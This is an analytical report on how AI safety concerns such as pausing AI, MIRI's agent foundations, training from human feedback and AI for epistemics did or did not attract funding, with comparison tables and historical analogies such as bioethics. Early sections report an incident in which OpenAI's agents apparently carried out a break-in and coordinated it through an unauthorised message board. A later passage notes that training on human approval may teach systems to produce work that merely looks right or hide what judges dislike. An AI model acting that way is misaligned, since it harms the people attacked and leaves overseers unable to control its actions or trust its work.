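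The mood had begun to change before the break-in. Anthropic had called for a way to pause nearly seven weeks before OpenAI's disclosure, and in June Amodei had also complained, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, that politics was moving far too slowly for AI. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* describes the statement as building directly on Anthropic's call. The statement is about automated AI research, the subject of Anthropic's June warning, and doesn't mention the break-in. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had helped to shape the statement's language. A week would be very little time to agree on a text with rival companies and collect over 1,100 signatures, so the organisers had probably begun earlier.

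The pattern of signatures also fits an older division. Andrew Trask compared the signatures with each company's staff count on LinkedIn and found that about 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, against 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and DeepMind. Anthropic was founded over safety worries and had already asked for a pause mechanism. If the break-in had been the main reason to sign, one might expect the highest rate at the company whose agents carried it out. The evidence is rough, since LinkedIn counts are approximate and employees may find it easier to sign when their chief executive has.

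The break-in probably mattered most at OpenAI. Altman, usually an advocate of speed, called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced the company to pause training. He later said in a podcast that AI development might have to be paced to give society time to adapt. At least one OpenAI signatory wrote that recent events had shown the need for more work on alignment. Without the break-in, OpenAI might have endorsed the statement later or more cautiously, and others could more easily have dismissed the danger as theoretical.

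Mowshowitz's views changed in a similar way. He had already supported preparing for a slowdown, and the attack convinced him that OpenAI in particular might need to stop and fix its models. The blog post *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, on Astral Codex Ten, describes the statement as a landmark in work that MIRI, protest groups and the AI Futures Project had been doing for some time. According to the California State Senate, the legislators' call followed new reports of how OpenAI's agents had coordinated the attack through an unauthorised message board. The attack therefore sped up a shift that was already under way and made it respectable among politicians, much as ChatGPT had helped evaluators who already had a method.

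### Endorsement without much money

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI committed a sum of money in its statement of support. OpenAI said it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government, so the largest potential funder was the government being petitioned. Campaigners from two small groups, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped to organise the statement.

The nearest thing to dedicated funding again comes from the Future of Life Institute, whose *Multistakeholder engagement for safe and prosperous AI* programme offered up to $5 million for public outreach and grassroots organising. The programme covers AI policy in general, so only some of the money would pay for work on slowing AI, and even the full amount is half the $10 million bar. MIRI's large grants from Open Philanthropy were for technical research, so they can't fairly be counted. Some AI governance grants probably also pay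 for research on how to verify an international agreement, though it isn't labelled as work on a slowdown. Slowing AI is therefore a widely endorsed concern, and a few organisations employ people to work on it, but there isn't enough evidence to call it a funded cause.

That could change quickly. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruiter for Coefficient Giving's AI teams writes that dozens of philanthropists hope to deploy tens of billions of dollars in AI safety and governance over the next several years, and that the main shortage is of people to vet projects. In July, Guggenheim (2026) reported in his *AI & Tech Brief* that employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, many of them about to become very rich, were exploring philanthropy. Some of the people who signed the statement could fund the tools it called for. A slowdown would hurt the companies their fortunes depend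 on, which might make them hesitate, though it didn't stop them from signing.

Opponents have far more money at stake. Axios estimated that about 40% of the American stock market was tied to expectations about AI. Companies and officials also fear that China would overtake them if they slowed down alone, and an international agreement is supposed to remove that fear. Days before the statement, Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta backed a letter arguing that openly published models were the path to safety. On the day Meta's chief scientist signed the statement, Mark Zuckerberg said that rival labs' discourse was "overwhelmingly filled with doom". Demis Hassabis, Musk and Zuckerberg didn't sign the statement, and their companies didn't endorse it.

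The US administration has been willing to hold back particular AI products that it considered dangerous, but it has not backed a general slowdown. Over the summer it made Anthropic suspend two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and it delayed the full release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Altman said he had discussed the need for a general slowdown with White House officials, but the Associated Press reported that President Trump vowed in late September never to "stifle" AI. The accord Trump signed with six companies that month isn't legally enforceable.

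Some critics of pacing fear that any international body able to control AI development would become a tyranny. Mowshowitz dismisses those who say this about even the most preliminary cooperation, and he has a point, since the statement didn't propose such a body. But people worried about coups should still take the fear seriously, because an authority that could decide who trains the most powerful models would be an obvious target for anyone planning to seize power. Longview has asked for proposals on how to regulate AI without concentrating power, and on alternatives to governments taking over AI companies. The same donors may therefore end up funding both efforts to slow AI and efforts to prevent abuse of the power to slow it.

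## Concerns that stalled, faded or were absorbed

MIRI now campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development, but it used to work mostly on mathematics. Its research agenda, agent foundations, faded despite having a dedicated organisation, a literature and a large funder.

### Agent foundations

Agent foundations uses the mathematics of idealised agents to study what reliable reasoning and action would look like in any system, however people build it. One problem is logical uncertainty. Someone who has no time to check whether a huge number is prime should still be able to give sensible odds, but ordinary probability theory assumes a reasoner who already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. Another problem is how a system can reason dependably about a system like itself, which matters if AI will one day design its own successors.

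MIRI turned to this work in 2013, and in 2016 Open Philanthropy reviewed it before deciding how much to give. MIRI picked five recent results, and four technical advisers and eight outside academics did most of the reviewing. Daniel Dewey, a programme officer, spent about 100 hours on whether the agenda was relevant to safety. Open Philanthropy concluded that the results together amounted to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisers strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy decided against a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more researchers, and gave $500,000 instead.

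The review was careful, but the reviewers had their own views. All four advisers had just co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which started from ordinary machine learning. Christiano, who had thought about the subject longest, was the most optimistic about MIRI. The sample also favoured newer staff, at the funder's request. MIRI had predicted that reviewers without time for long discussions probably wouldn't be impressed, whether or not it had made progress. If so, no ordinary review could have won MIRI a large grant, and it had to rely on donors who already trusted it.

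Open Philanthropy's grants to MIRI still grew. It gave $3.75 million in 2017, largely because one outstanding machine learning researcher wrote a very positive review of "logical induction", MIRI's method for assigning odds to unproved statements. Open Philanthropy remained sceptical of the research overall, but it had by then made other AI grants and worried less that a large one would look like an endorsement. In 2019 it added $2,652,500 over two years, and in 2020 it gave $7,703,750, an amount a committee set by pooling its members' judgements. The four grants come to about $14.6 million, and their combined total passed $10 million in 2020. They supported everything MIRI did, however, so they don't prove that agent foundations was ever a funded cause in its own right.

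From 2017 MIRI worked mainly on a different programme, which looked for a new way to build AI that would be easier to understand than neural networks. MIRI kept most of that work private. In December 2020 its executive director, Nate Soares, wrote in *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) that the programme had "largely failed". His verdict did not cover agent foundations, and MIRI named two projects in that tradition as its most interesting public work of the year. One of them, infra-Bayesianism, deals with reasoners whose list of possible worlds may not include the real one.

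MIRI cut back its alignment research from late 2020, and the agent foundations team left at the end of June 2024. According to MIRI's newsletter, Soares and Yudkowsky, who had sponsored the team inside the organisation, came to doubt as AI advanced that this kind of work would produce significant results in time. In a late 2023 poll of most MIRI researchers, the median forecast put general AI nine years away. Lack of money wasn't the reason for the cuts. MIRI spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2023, and expected to end 2024 with $16 million in reserve, enough for just over two years (MIRI, 2024).

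The rapid AI progress that brought money to AI safety also made the field's oldest technical agenda look too slow. Open Philanthropy's advisers had raised a similar objection in 2016, but MIRI's leaders did not act on it for several more years.

The team had no other employer to go to. MIRI considered keeping it as an independent group with earmarked money, as it had done for another project, but decided against it. In August 2024, Abram Demski, one of the researchers, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that he had been out of a job for over a month and had not yet found funding. Some related mathematics continued elsewhere. ALTER (2024), an Israeli nonprofit, reported new work on infra-Bayesianism that year and hoped for funding from ARIA, the British research agency.

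Readers of MIRI's newsletter disagreed about the decision. One argued that a campaign to buy time makes most sense if somebody uses the time for research, and asked why MIRI wouldn't at least host the researchers. Someone at MIRI replied that the research was worth having, but that MIRI's leaders had too little hope in agent foundations in particular. Another reader had drafted an open letter against the split, arguing that the theory should be ready in case AI systems could soon help to develop it. After talking to the team, that reader concluded that it would be healthier raising its own money and setting its own agenda.

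### MIRI returns to the public

*MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, by MIRI's new chief executive (Malo, 2024), put policy and communications ahead of research. MIRI wanted an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people. Its leaders had little hope left for technical solutions, and the public had responded better than they expected. An article by Yudkowsky calling for an indefinite worldwide moratorium had been the most-read page on *Time*'s website for a week. At a US Senate forum, the majority leader opened by asking the guests how likely they thought AI was to lead to doomsday. In a dissenting note to the update, a colleague argued that research was still MIRI's greater advantage in the medium to long term.

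MIRI expected to spend about $12 million over 2024 and 2025. Donors had given much of its reserve for alignment research, so the money is awkward to count as support for slowing AI, though MIRI increasingly spent it on that. MIRI didn't know how many of its 2019 research funders would also back a campaign. *AI StopWatch*, the commentary service described in MIRI's *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026), covers jobs, robots and privacy as well as extinction. MIRI hopes that people who come for the other subjects will listen to it on the long-term danger.

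### Molecular nanotechnology and cryonics

In *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (2017), a study for Open Philanthropy, former MIRI director Luke Muehlhauser examined how young fields grow. He chose cases partly for their similarity to AI risk research as it stood in mid-2016. Two of the fields had hardly grown in decades.

Cryonics preserves people at very low temperatures once medicine can no longer help them, in the hope that future doctors will revive them. It began in the 1960s, and about 250 people had undergone it by the mid-2010s. Eric Drexler's 1986 book *Engines of Creation* described molecular nanotechnology, a proposal for tiny machines called assemblers that would build almost any object by placing atoms precisely. When the US government launched its National Nanotechnology Initiative, it largely excluded Drexler and funded more feasible work in chemistry and materials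 science.

Muehlhauser noticed that advocates of both ideas had made similar mistakes. They wrote for a popular audience before doing much technical work, and the publicity annoyed scientists in the neighbouring fields, cryobiology and chemistry. Some of these scientists wrongly assumed that the publicity had brought in large sums of money. The advocates also disparaged these fields, the obvious sources of recruits and research money. The scientists then shut them out. According to one cryonicist's history, cryobiologists changed society bylaws to keep cryonicists from joining, threatened to boycott the only supplier of suitable storage vessels, and called cryonicists frauds until the cryonicists threatened to sue.

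This is a weak explanation for the slow growth. Muehlhauser was very uncertain about it, and thought that doubts about whether either idea could work might fully explain the slow growth. He had looked at these cases quickly, and he warned that the cryonicist's history might be biased. He also identified the shared mistakes after he knew how both cases had turned out. Testing whether those mistakes mattered would require a comparison with fields that made them and still grew.

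The Singularity Institute held public summits every year from 2006 to 2012, according to Timelines Wiki, and turned to full-time technical research only in 2013. Open Philanthropy wrote in 2016 that the institute's undiplomatic manner had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the alignment problem, or afraid to be associated with it. Funding for AI safety nonetheless passed $10 million in 2015. Bioethics, another of Muehlhauser's cases, also flourished even though bioethicists annoyed doctors.

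AI visibly kept improving, while nobody revived a cryonics patient or built a molecular assembler, which supports the feasibility explanation. But AI safety also had better advocates by 2015, including Bostrom at Oxford and Russell at Berkeley, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

Antagonism may affect who gets funded more than whether funding comes. Government money for nanotechnology went to chemists and materials scientists. In AI safety, too, Russell's centre and OpenAI received far more than MIRI. MIRI's return to public campaigning risks repeating this. One reader of its 2024 newsletter complained that MIRI spent too little effort answering well-informed technical critics, and warned that AI researchers who thought MIRI discredited would be less willing to accept a halt.

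### Training from human feedback

People still use the word "nanotechnology", but mostly for work that has little to do with Drexler's assemblers. Something similar can happen to a safety technique once companies find it useful.

To train a system from human feedback, people repeatedly choose the better of two of its outputs. A reward model learns to predict their choices. The developer then trains the system to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly, so nobody has to write down exactly what a good output is. Christiano, Jan Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind demonstrated the method in 2017. For example, they taught a simulated figure to do a backflip, which is easy to recognise but very hard to specify in a formula. Human values are also hard to specify, which made the method attractive to people worried about misaligned AI.

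Reinforcement learning from human feedback needed no campaign to spread. OpenAI found that it could turn a model that only continues text into an assistant that follows instructions, and used it to train ChatGPT. Preprints on the method and its close relatives numbered about 25 in 2021, 43 in 2022, 275 in 2023, 1,010 in 2024 and 1,777 in 2025. These counts include papers on direct preference optimization, a later, simpler method that learns from people's choices without a separate reward model. Most of the papers are ordinary machine learning research.

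Philanthropists gave little money specifically for the method. Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI may have funded some of the early research, but after that, companies had strong reasons to fund it themselves. Their spending must have passed $10 million long ago, though none has published a figure.

Whether this absorption was a success depends on what the concern was. If it was that people can't spell out everything they want from a machine, few safety ideas have been more successful. Developers now routinely train commercial chatbots to follow instructions that no programmer anticipated. Work that pays for itself also doesn't depend on a single donor or two sympathetic directors.

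The method's developers were worried about a harder problem, which was how to train systems more capable than their human judges. Judges can reward only what they can assess, so training such a system on their approval may teach it to produce work that merely looks right, or to hide what they would dislike. Neither Christiano nor Leike acted as though the method had solved this. Christiano left OpenAI to do theoretical work at ARC. Leike co-led OpenAI's short-lived team on controlling superhuman AI. When the team closed, he said that it had struggled to get computing power and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", as MIRI reported at the time.

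OpenAI thus kept the part of the work that customers wanted and broke up the team working on the rest. Some people worried about AI would even call the method a setback, because it made chatbots good enough to sell and so intensified the race to build stronger ones. This is hard to assess, since companies had strong reasons to find some way to make their models usable. Absorption worked for the part of the concern that overlapped with a good product. The rest still needs separate funders, who may be harder to find if people assume that the companies have dealt with it.

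### AI for epistemics

AI for epistemics means AI tools that help people reason and find out what is true, for example by gathering evidence, checking arguments or making forecasts. Most young concerns get funding last, but in this field money seemed to be available before there was much to spend it on.

Manifold, a prediction-market company, hosts undated notes that grew out of a workshop and hackathon on the subject. Participants thought money was less of a problem than in other new fields. They mentioned Open Philanthropy and Ought, a nonprofit that had built an AI research assistant, and concluded that they could probably get funding but had no "shovel-ready uses for it". They considered "how to turn money into a new field" as one alternative title for an essay on the subject.

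The participants lacked founders, so most of their ideas were ways to find them. Hackathons attract talented people and sort them quickly, but according to the notes, these events have a poor record of producing finished projects. Fellowships pay newcomers while they look for a project, but are more common for research and writing than for building products. Another idea was to get influential writers interested. Scott Alexander's essays on prediction markets had helped bring about Manifold itself, and the participants wondered whether the new field just needed someone to make it their "thing".

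Beth Barnes began working on dangerous-capability evaluations when hardly anyone outside the AI companies did. A founder in AI for epistemics has a less obvious opening, because the frontier labs already sell assistants that summarise evidence and criticise arguments. A new organisation must find something useful that the labs neglect, such as showing users when an answer deserves their trust. The labs could also absorb the most marketable parts of this concern. Interest from funders isn't a commitment, so the notes don't show how close AI for epistemics came to $10 million.

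### Which factors each concern had

Suffering risks, which had a committed donor but stayed small, belong in the same comparison. The sample is still skewed towards concerns that left records. Each of these left at least a book, a grant record or some workshop notes, whereas a concern that never attracted an organisation leaves almost no evidence to count. Career advice plays no visible part in the five cases below.

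| Concern | Factors present | Missing or unclear | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | Published research agenda; MIRI; grants from a large funder | Few advocates at the funder for the research itself; no known hiring by a frontier lab; no triggering event | Lost its main employer in 2024 |
| Molecular nanotechnology | *Engines of Creation*; committed advocates and some private donors | No champion inside the government programme | Others got the name and the public money |
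| Cryonics | Dedicated companies; some private donors | No large funder; hostile neighbouring scientists | Small after half a century |
| Training from human feedback | The 2017 paper; researchers already at frontier labs; ChatGPT, itself a product of the method | No dedicated organisation; hardly any grants by name | Standard practice, with the harder problem unsolved |
| AI for epistemics | Interested funders; at least one nonprofit | Founders; an agreed landmark text; a triggering event | Money within reach, few projects ready when the notes were written |

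## What the cases share and where they differ

AI for epistemics had interested funders but few founders. Agent foundations had founders, a literature and a well-funded employer, but still lost its institutional home. Comparing all fourteen concerns helps show what separates these two from those that became funded causes.

The first seven rows of the table cover concerns that have passed $10 million, or probably have. The other seven either stalled or left no reliable total. They aren't all failures, since the campaign against autonomous weapons built a field and extreme power concentration has probably passed $10 million too. "None" means that no example has been found, and "unknown" means that the evidence is inconclusive.

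| Concern | Landmark text | Dedicated organisation | Champion | Frontier-lab hiring | Career listing | Triggering event | Passed $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety as a whole | *Superintelligence*, 2014 | Singularity Institute, 2000 | Karnofsky, 2014–16 | About 2015 | Listed, first date unknown | None clear | 2015 |
| Interpretability | *Circuits*, 2020 | Goodfire and others, 2024 | Olah and Amodei, 2021 | Google and OpenAI, by 2020 | No entry of its own | None | By May 2024, probably earlier |
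| Dangerous-capability evaluations | None clear | ARC Evals, 2022 | Hogarth, 2023 | OpenAI, 2023 | No entry of its own | ChatGPT, 2022 | November 2023 |
| Suffering risks | None | Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), 2013 | CLR staff advising Macroscopic, 2021 | None | Listed, date unknown | None | By 2024 |
| Cooperative AI | *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, 2020 | Cooperative AI Foundation, 2021 | CLR staff advising Macroscopic, 2021 | DeepMind, by 2020 | No entry of its own | None | May 2021 |
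| AI welfare | *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, 2024 | NYU programme, 2022; Eleos AI, 2024 | Freitas-Groff at Longview, 2025 | Anthropic, 2024 | Listed, date unknown | None with a date | Probably 2025 or 2026 |
| Training from human feedback | The 2017 paper | None | Unknown | OpenAI and DeepMind, by 2017 | Unknown | ChatGPT, 2022 | Yes, year unknown |
| Autonomous weapons | *Losing Humanity*, 2012 | Committee for Robot Arms Control, 2009 | Goose and Wareham, 2011–12 | None | No entry of its own | None | Unknown |
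| Extreme power concentration | *AI-Enabled Coups*, 2025 | None; Forethought also covers other subjects | Unknown | None | April 2025 | None clear | Unknown, probably yes |
| Slowing AI development | Pause letter, 2023 | MIRI, from 2024 | None with money | None | No entry of its own | ChatGPT, 2022; Hugging Face attack, 2026 | Unknown |
| Agent foundations | MIRI's research agenda, year unknown | MIRI, from 2013 | None at a large funder | None | Unknown | None | Unknown; 2020 for MIRI as a whole |
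| Molecular nanotechnology | *Engines of Creation*, 1986 | Unknown | None | Not applicable | Not applicable | None | Unknown |
| Cryonics | Unknown | Companies, year unknown | None | Not applicable | Not applicable | None | Unknown |
| AI for epistemics | None agreed | Ought, year unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | None | Unknown |

### Which factors separate the two groups

Counting generously, by accepting MIRI's agenda and the pause letter as landmark texts and Ought as a dedicated organisation, gives these totals.

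| Factor | Seven funded concerns | Other seven |
|---|---|---|
| Landmark text | 5 | 5 |
| Dedicated organisation | 6 | 5 |
| Champion | 6 | 1 |
| Frontier-lab hiring | 6 | 0 |
| Career listing with a known date | 0 | 1 |
| Triggering event | 2 | 1 |

Landmark texts are equally common in both groups, so they can't explain why some concerns found money and others didn't. Dedicated organisations explain the difference only slightly better. No factor occurs in all seven funded concerns, but each had a champion, staff inside a frontier lab, or both. Among the other concerns, only autonomous weapons had either. Amodei advocates slowing AI, but Anthropic has not announced any money for it.

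The link between champions and funding is weaker than it looks. It is partly circular, because a champion is by definition someone who argued successfully. Advocates whose funder said no are mostly missing from the record, though the 2016 review of MIRI mentions one adviser, Christiano, who was more optimistic than the rest.

A concern's funding total also grows faster when labs hire people to work on it than when other employers do. AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), an early attempt to add up the field's spending, notes that a researcher who left a thinly funded nonprofit for OpenAI might cost about ten times as much, without necessarily having ten times the effect. It assumed roughly $300,000 a year for each company researcher, including computing. At that rate, 33 researchers cost about $10 million a year, a total CLR took about eleven years to reach.

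The seven successes are also not independent. The same advisers and donor supported work on both suffering risks and cooperative AI. Amodei advised Open Philanthropy, co-founded Anthropic and appeared on the Cooperative AI Foundation's list of prospective trustees. The Future of Life Institute distributed Musk's money, published the pause letter, campaigns against autonomous weapons and ran the first grant programme on power concentration. It could afford to act early on several concerns because it received a cryptocurrency donation worth about $665 million in 2021. Perhaps half a dozen funders made most of the decisions in the table's fourteen rows.

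### Order and gaps

The factors come in no fixed order. AI safety had an organisation first, then a text, then money. Interpretability researchers already had company salaries when they wrote *Circuits*, and most of the specialist organisations came last. In evaluations, ARC Evals was working before ChatGPT launched, the British government announced its £100 million five months after the launch, and OpenAI's Preparedness team followed in the autumn. AI welfare received its largest known gift four months before Anthropic's hire and six months before the landmark report.

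Someone was already working on each of the funded concerns before the text or event that usually gets the credit. The same is true of some of the others. Wagner, for example, put stable totalitarianism, which is closely related to extreme power concentration, on his list of candidate causes in 2023, more than a year before *AI-Enabled Coups* was published.

The time from a cause's first dedicated organisation to $10 million in funding ranged from zero for cooperative AI to fourteen and a half years for AI safety. Evaluations took about a year, AI welfare three or four, and suffering risks about eleven. The longest waits began earliest, when no large funder took an interest in such subjects. CLR, for example, had been running for six years when its largest known donor, Macroscopic, was founded in 2019. The gap therefore mostly reflects how long a cause had to wait for a potential funder, and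 much less the strength of its arguments.

Once a cause had an interested funder, the last step was quick. Human Rights Watch went from an internal planning memo to a public campaign in 18 months. Britain went from a taskforce to an institute with a testing mandate in seven months. Musk announced his pledge in the same month as the Puerto Rico conference.

Committed money takes longer to become research. AI Impacts tried to count money when people did the work, rather than when a donor announced a grant. In 2014 almost all AI safety work took place at MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute, which together spent $1.75 million. Total spending was about $3.3 million in 2015 and $6.6 million in 2016. On these figures, spending since the start of 2014 passed $10 million late in 2016, nearly two years after Musk's pledge took commitments past that mark. Counting spending from before 2014 would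 bring that date forward a little. Part of the delay comes from AI Impacts' assumption that the Future of Life Institute's grantees spent nothing in 2015 while universities processed the money.

AI Impacts forecast spending of $10.5 million for 2017. Open Philanthropy alone awarded $43.2 million that year, most of it in a grant to OpenAI that the funder announced after the forecast. Measuring a concern's growth by award dates therefore makes it look earlier and more sudden than the growth in actual work.

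### Cause, carrier or result

A factor caused the funding if the funder would probably not have given the money without it. It channeled the funding if it gave an already willing funder a way to spend the money. It resulted from the funding if the money paid for it or attracted it.

The evidence that a text caused funding is strongest for *Superintelligence*, because Karnofsky said its reception was the most important reason he changed his mind. Campos and Schiff write that Bostrom had talked with MIRI's members on mailing lists for more than a decade, and that he drew largely on ideas from MIRI and his own institute. So MIRI probably helped to bring about the funding, though it received little of the money.

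*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* attracted funding because Macroscopic's advisers already cared about the subject. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* was closer to a result of funding, since one of the two organisations behind it had received $6 million in endowments six months earlier. Nobody has shown that a future funder commissioned any of the AI texts, but an outsider would have trouble detecting this, particularly where a funder's advisers and a text's authors belonged to the same circle.

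Organisations have played all three parts. ARC Evals supplied a method and an example for British funders to copy. The Cooperative AI Foundation was the first thing Macroscopic's $15 million paid for. AI safety also shows how money creates employers. By AI Impacts' count, more than 50 organisations had explicit AI safety programmes in 2016, compared with essentially two in 2014, and the Future of Life Institute's grants had set off much of the smaller-scale technical work. If a donor spreads money widely, a cause can gain within two years the several independent employers that make it a field. Suffering risks never gained them because most of the money went to one charity.

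In most cases, the most likely cause of funding was a champion, meaning someone with influence over a budget who accepted the arguments for the cause. The arguments for AI safety, cooperative AI and a ban on autonomous weapons had existed for years, and support came when such a person accepted them. Hogarth is a doubtful example, because the British government had announced its funding before it appointed him.

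Lab hiring caused the funding of interpretability and of training from human feedback, because the labs paid for the work. In AI safety as a whole, lab hiring mostly came later and on a small scale. At the end of 2016, Google DeepMind had the equivalent of three or four full-time safety researchers, most of whom had just joined, while MIRI had seven research fellows. Anthropic's hire for AI welfare also came after the largest gift, though it probably helped attract the next donors.

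ChatGPT is the only triggering event that can credibly be linked to funding, and only for evaluations. The only career listing with a firm date, the one for power concentration, may have led to funding by sending applicants to funders, but a single case is too little evidence to say more.

### What each payer needed to see

| Payer | Concerns | What persuaded it | What it didn't require |
|---|---|---|---|
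| Philanthropic funder | AI safety, cooperative AI, AI welfare | Experts without a strong rebuttal, respected names, trusted advisers | Research results or public support |
| Advocacy network | Autonomous weapons | A clear demand that its staff knew how to campaign for, and partners ready to join | Known victims |
| Company | Interpretability, training from human feedback | Founders or employees who already cared about the problem, and later a use in products | Outside endorsement |
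| State | Evaluations | Public alarm, a procedure it could copy and a political reason to act | A new law or agreement on which danger mattered most |

None of the backers waited for proof that the danger was real, and perhaps nobody could have supplied it. Each needed a proposal that fitted what it already did. Philanthropists judge people and arguments, campaigners look for a demand to make, companies hire researchers, and ministers want an announcement they can make within months. The AI concerns that grew most could be framed to suit several kinds of funder. Interpretability got money from companies, then philanthropists, then the National Science Foundation and investors, while work on suffering risks has depended on private donors throughout.

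Governments began funding the AI concerns only after a company or a philanthropist had paid for the early work, and they brought their own priorities, as the renamed institutes in London and Washington show.

### Papers and money

Funding and research rarely begin at the same time, as one would expect if different funders leave different kinds of records. In interpretability, the papers seem to have come before the grants, even with the LessWrong dataset's grant figure corrected, because companies paid the researchers' salaries.

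In governance, meaning research on the laws, standards and institutions that should control AI, the money by contrast came before there was much literature, mainly because one funder decided to create an institution. In 2019 Open Philanthropy committed $55 million over five years to found the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, which studies the policy questions raised by new technologies. Other governance grants were small until they rose from about $1.5 million in 2020 to $18.4 million in 2023. Grants in 2018 and from 2020 to 2023 totaled $34.2 million, well short of the one grant to Georgetown.

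Part of this gap comes from how the work is counted. Policy researchers write reports and brief officials, and a search of preprints misses most of that. Agent foundations also seems to have had a lot of funding for the number of papers it produced, though the difference is exaggerated because the field was named late and some of MIRI's work was unpublished. Paper counts are a poor guide to whether a funder got much for its money, but they show that publishing a lot was neither necessary nor sufficient for grants.

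### Bioethics as a test from outside AI

Muehlhauser searched for patterns like these outside AI before most of the concerns in the table had any funding. He collected candidate cases from his employer's earlier research, an almanac of American philanthropy and colleagues' suggestions. He looked for cases that resembled AI risk research and had good histories to draw on. He read or skimmed more than 50 books but examined only bioethics fairly thoroughly. He spent less than ten hours on the conservative legal movement in the United States.

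Muehlhauser concluded that most of the obvious ways to build a field, such as paying for conferences, fellowships, professorships and research centres, have been tried before and often work. He also found that fields differ hugely in who funds them, how actively the funders steer, and how much growth comes from deliberate effort rather than outside events. The first conclusion may partly reflect a tendency to study successes. Many of the other studies listed in Open Philanthropy's *History of Philanthropy* concern campaigns that reached their goal, including those for marriage equality and the Affordable Care Act, the American health insurance law. Muehlhauser did include two less successful fields, cryonics and molecular nanotechnology.

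Bioethics is the study of moral questions in medicine and biology. For decades people had treated doctors as the authorities on these questions, and doctors mostly thought that ethics meant treating patients competently. From the 1960s, harder questions arose from new techniques such as heart transplants and from scandals such as the Tuskegee experiment, in which American researchers left Black men's syphilis untreated. The medical profession largely regarded these questions as a distraction. Theologians and philosophers took them up full time and began to call themselves bioethicists. When government commissions and courts needed advice in the 1970s and 1980s, they were the experts available.

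In 1972 none of the 94 American medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics. By 1984, 84% of schools did, and teachers used *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, written by two bioethicists, because doctors had produced no textbooks. Hospital ethics committees spread even faster, from 4.3% of larger hospitals in a 1983 survey to 60% by 1985, after a presidential commission published a model law for setting them up.

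The best evidence about causes comes from Baker, a historian of medical ethics whom Muehlhauser quotes at length. Europe had the same, equally disruptive new techniques but didn't develop a comparable bioethics profession. The American Medical Association had left ethical standards to each doctor's conscience from 1903 until the 1970s, so officials had to look elsewhere for guidance. Dutch and British medical societies kept their authority. The Dutch society negotiated the rules on euthanasia with the legal authorities, and bioethicists had no part in any major decision. On this account, a triggering event creates an opening for newcomers only if the established profession declines to fill it.

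People from outside computer science filled a similar gap when AI safety began. Since 2023, though, the leading companies have tested their own models, written their own safety policies and chosen which outside evaluators to admit. They look more like the Dutch doctors than the American ones, and independent evaluators could end up with the secondary role that European bioethicists had.

Philanthropists paid for much of the early work. Muehlhauser estimates that $10 million to $20 million in funding from the late 1960s through the 1970s probably played a major part in transforming medical ethics. The Rockefeller Foundation helped start the Hastings Center, the first major institute, in 1969. The National Endowment for the Humanities, a federal agency, also contributed, whereas no government was among the first funders in the AI cases. The Kennedy Foundation funded a second institute in 1971,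 which had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students within three years. That institute's early hires wrote the *Principles* and the Belmont Report, the field's other founding document, so the funding led to the landmark texts.

Muehlhauser thinks the field would have grown much more slowly without these donors, but says it is hard to be sure. He also warns that his summary might be substantially wrong, because he relied on a few published histories.

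His quicker cases are useful mainly for checking particular factors. Philanthropists also funded Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring*, a founding text of American environmentalism, so there too the money came before the famous book. Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* appeared in 1975, but large philanthropists entered animal welfare only recently. More than half of about 40 leaders of the movement named the book as an influence on them. It recruited advocates decades before it could have persuaded a big donor, and a table of funding dates would miss that effect.

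Champions mattered in these cases too. Henry Manne, who promoted the economic analysis of law, interested the Olin Foundation in the subject, and it became the largest funder for decades. According to the political scientist Steven Teles, whose history of the conservative legal movement Muehlhauser relies on, the movement's donors backed individuals they trusted and accepted goals that were hard to measure. Karnofsky's reliance on a few friends for his view of AI was therefore less unusual than it may seem. A large funder could also succeed without most of the other factors. The Hartford Foundation decided in the early 1980s to build up American geriatrics, a small but established speciality, and had made 560 grants worth $451 million by 2012. Muehlhauser's account of this effort mentions no scandal or famous book.

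Neoliberalism, the movement for freer markets and smaller government, resembles dangerous-capability evaluations in its timing. Its thinkers had developed their ideas for decades and were ready when the economic troubles of the 1970s discredited the alternatives. But Muehlhauser suspects the biggest reason for its success was that its policies benefited large companies and rich people, who could pay to spread them. Interpretability has some of the same advantage, but advocates for causes whose remedies would cost these backers money can't count on it.

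### Elite causes and mass movements

Environmentalism grew without such an advantage. Muehlhauser found that environmentalism and animal advocacy were funded mainly by many small donors, while most of his other cases depended on a few large ones. Environmentalists often obstructed big businesses' projects, and some of their campaigns benefited only wildlife. Even so, the share of Americans who named pollution among the problems that most needed government attention rose from 17% in 1965 to 53% in 1970.

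Campos and Schiff similarly describe the effort to reduce extreme AI risks as an elite project that framed its problem as a technical one for researchers to solve, while climate and animal campaigners presented theirs as social problems early on. That framing limited who could help, because most people can eat less meat or join a march but few can do research on advanced AI. It also left the field dependent on a few rich donors, a weakness that became obvious when FTX collapsed.

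They think the field also lacks ways of putting pressure on companies. Henry Spira, an animal campaigner with few resources, got firms such as Revlon to change their practices by combining hostile advertisements and demonstrations with frequent talks with their employees. A movement may also gain from having radical members, because extreme demands can make moderate ones easier to accept, which is called the radical flank effect. Researchers disagree about how often this happens, and radicals sometimes damage the moderates instead. In AI, the call for a six-month pause in spring 2023 may have had a small radical flank effect by making the evaluators' request for testing look modest.

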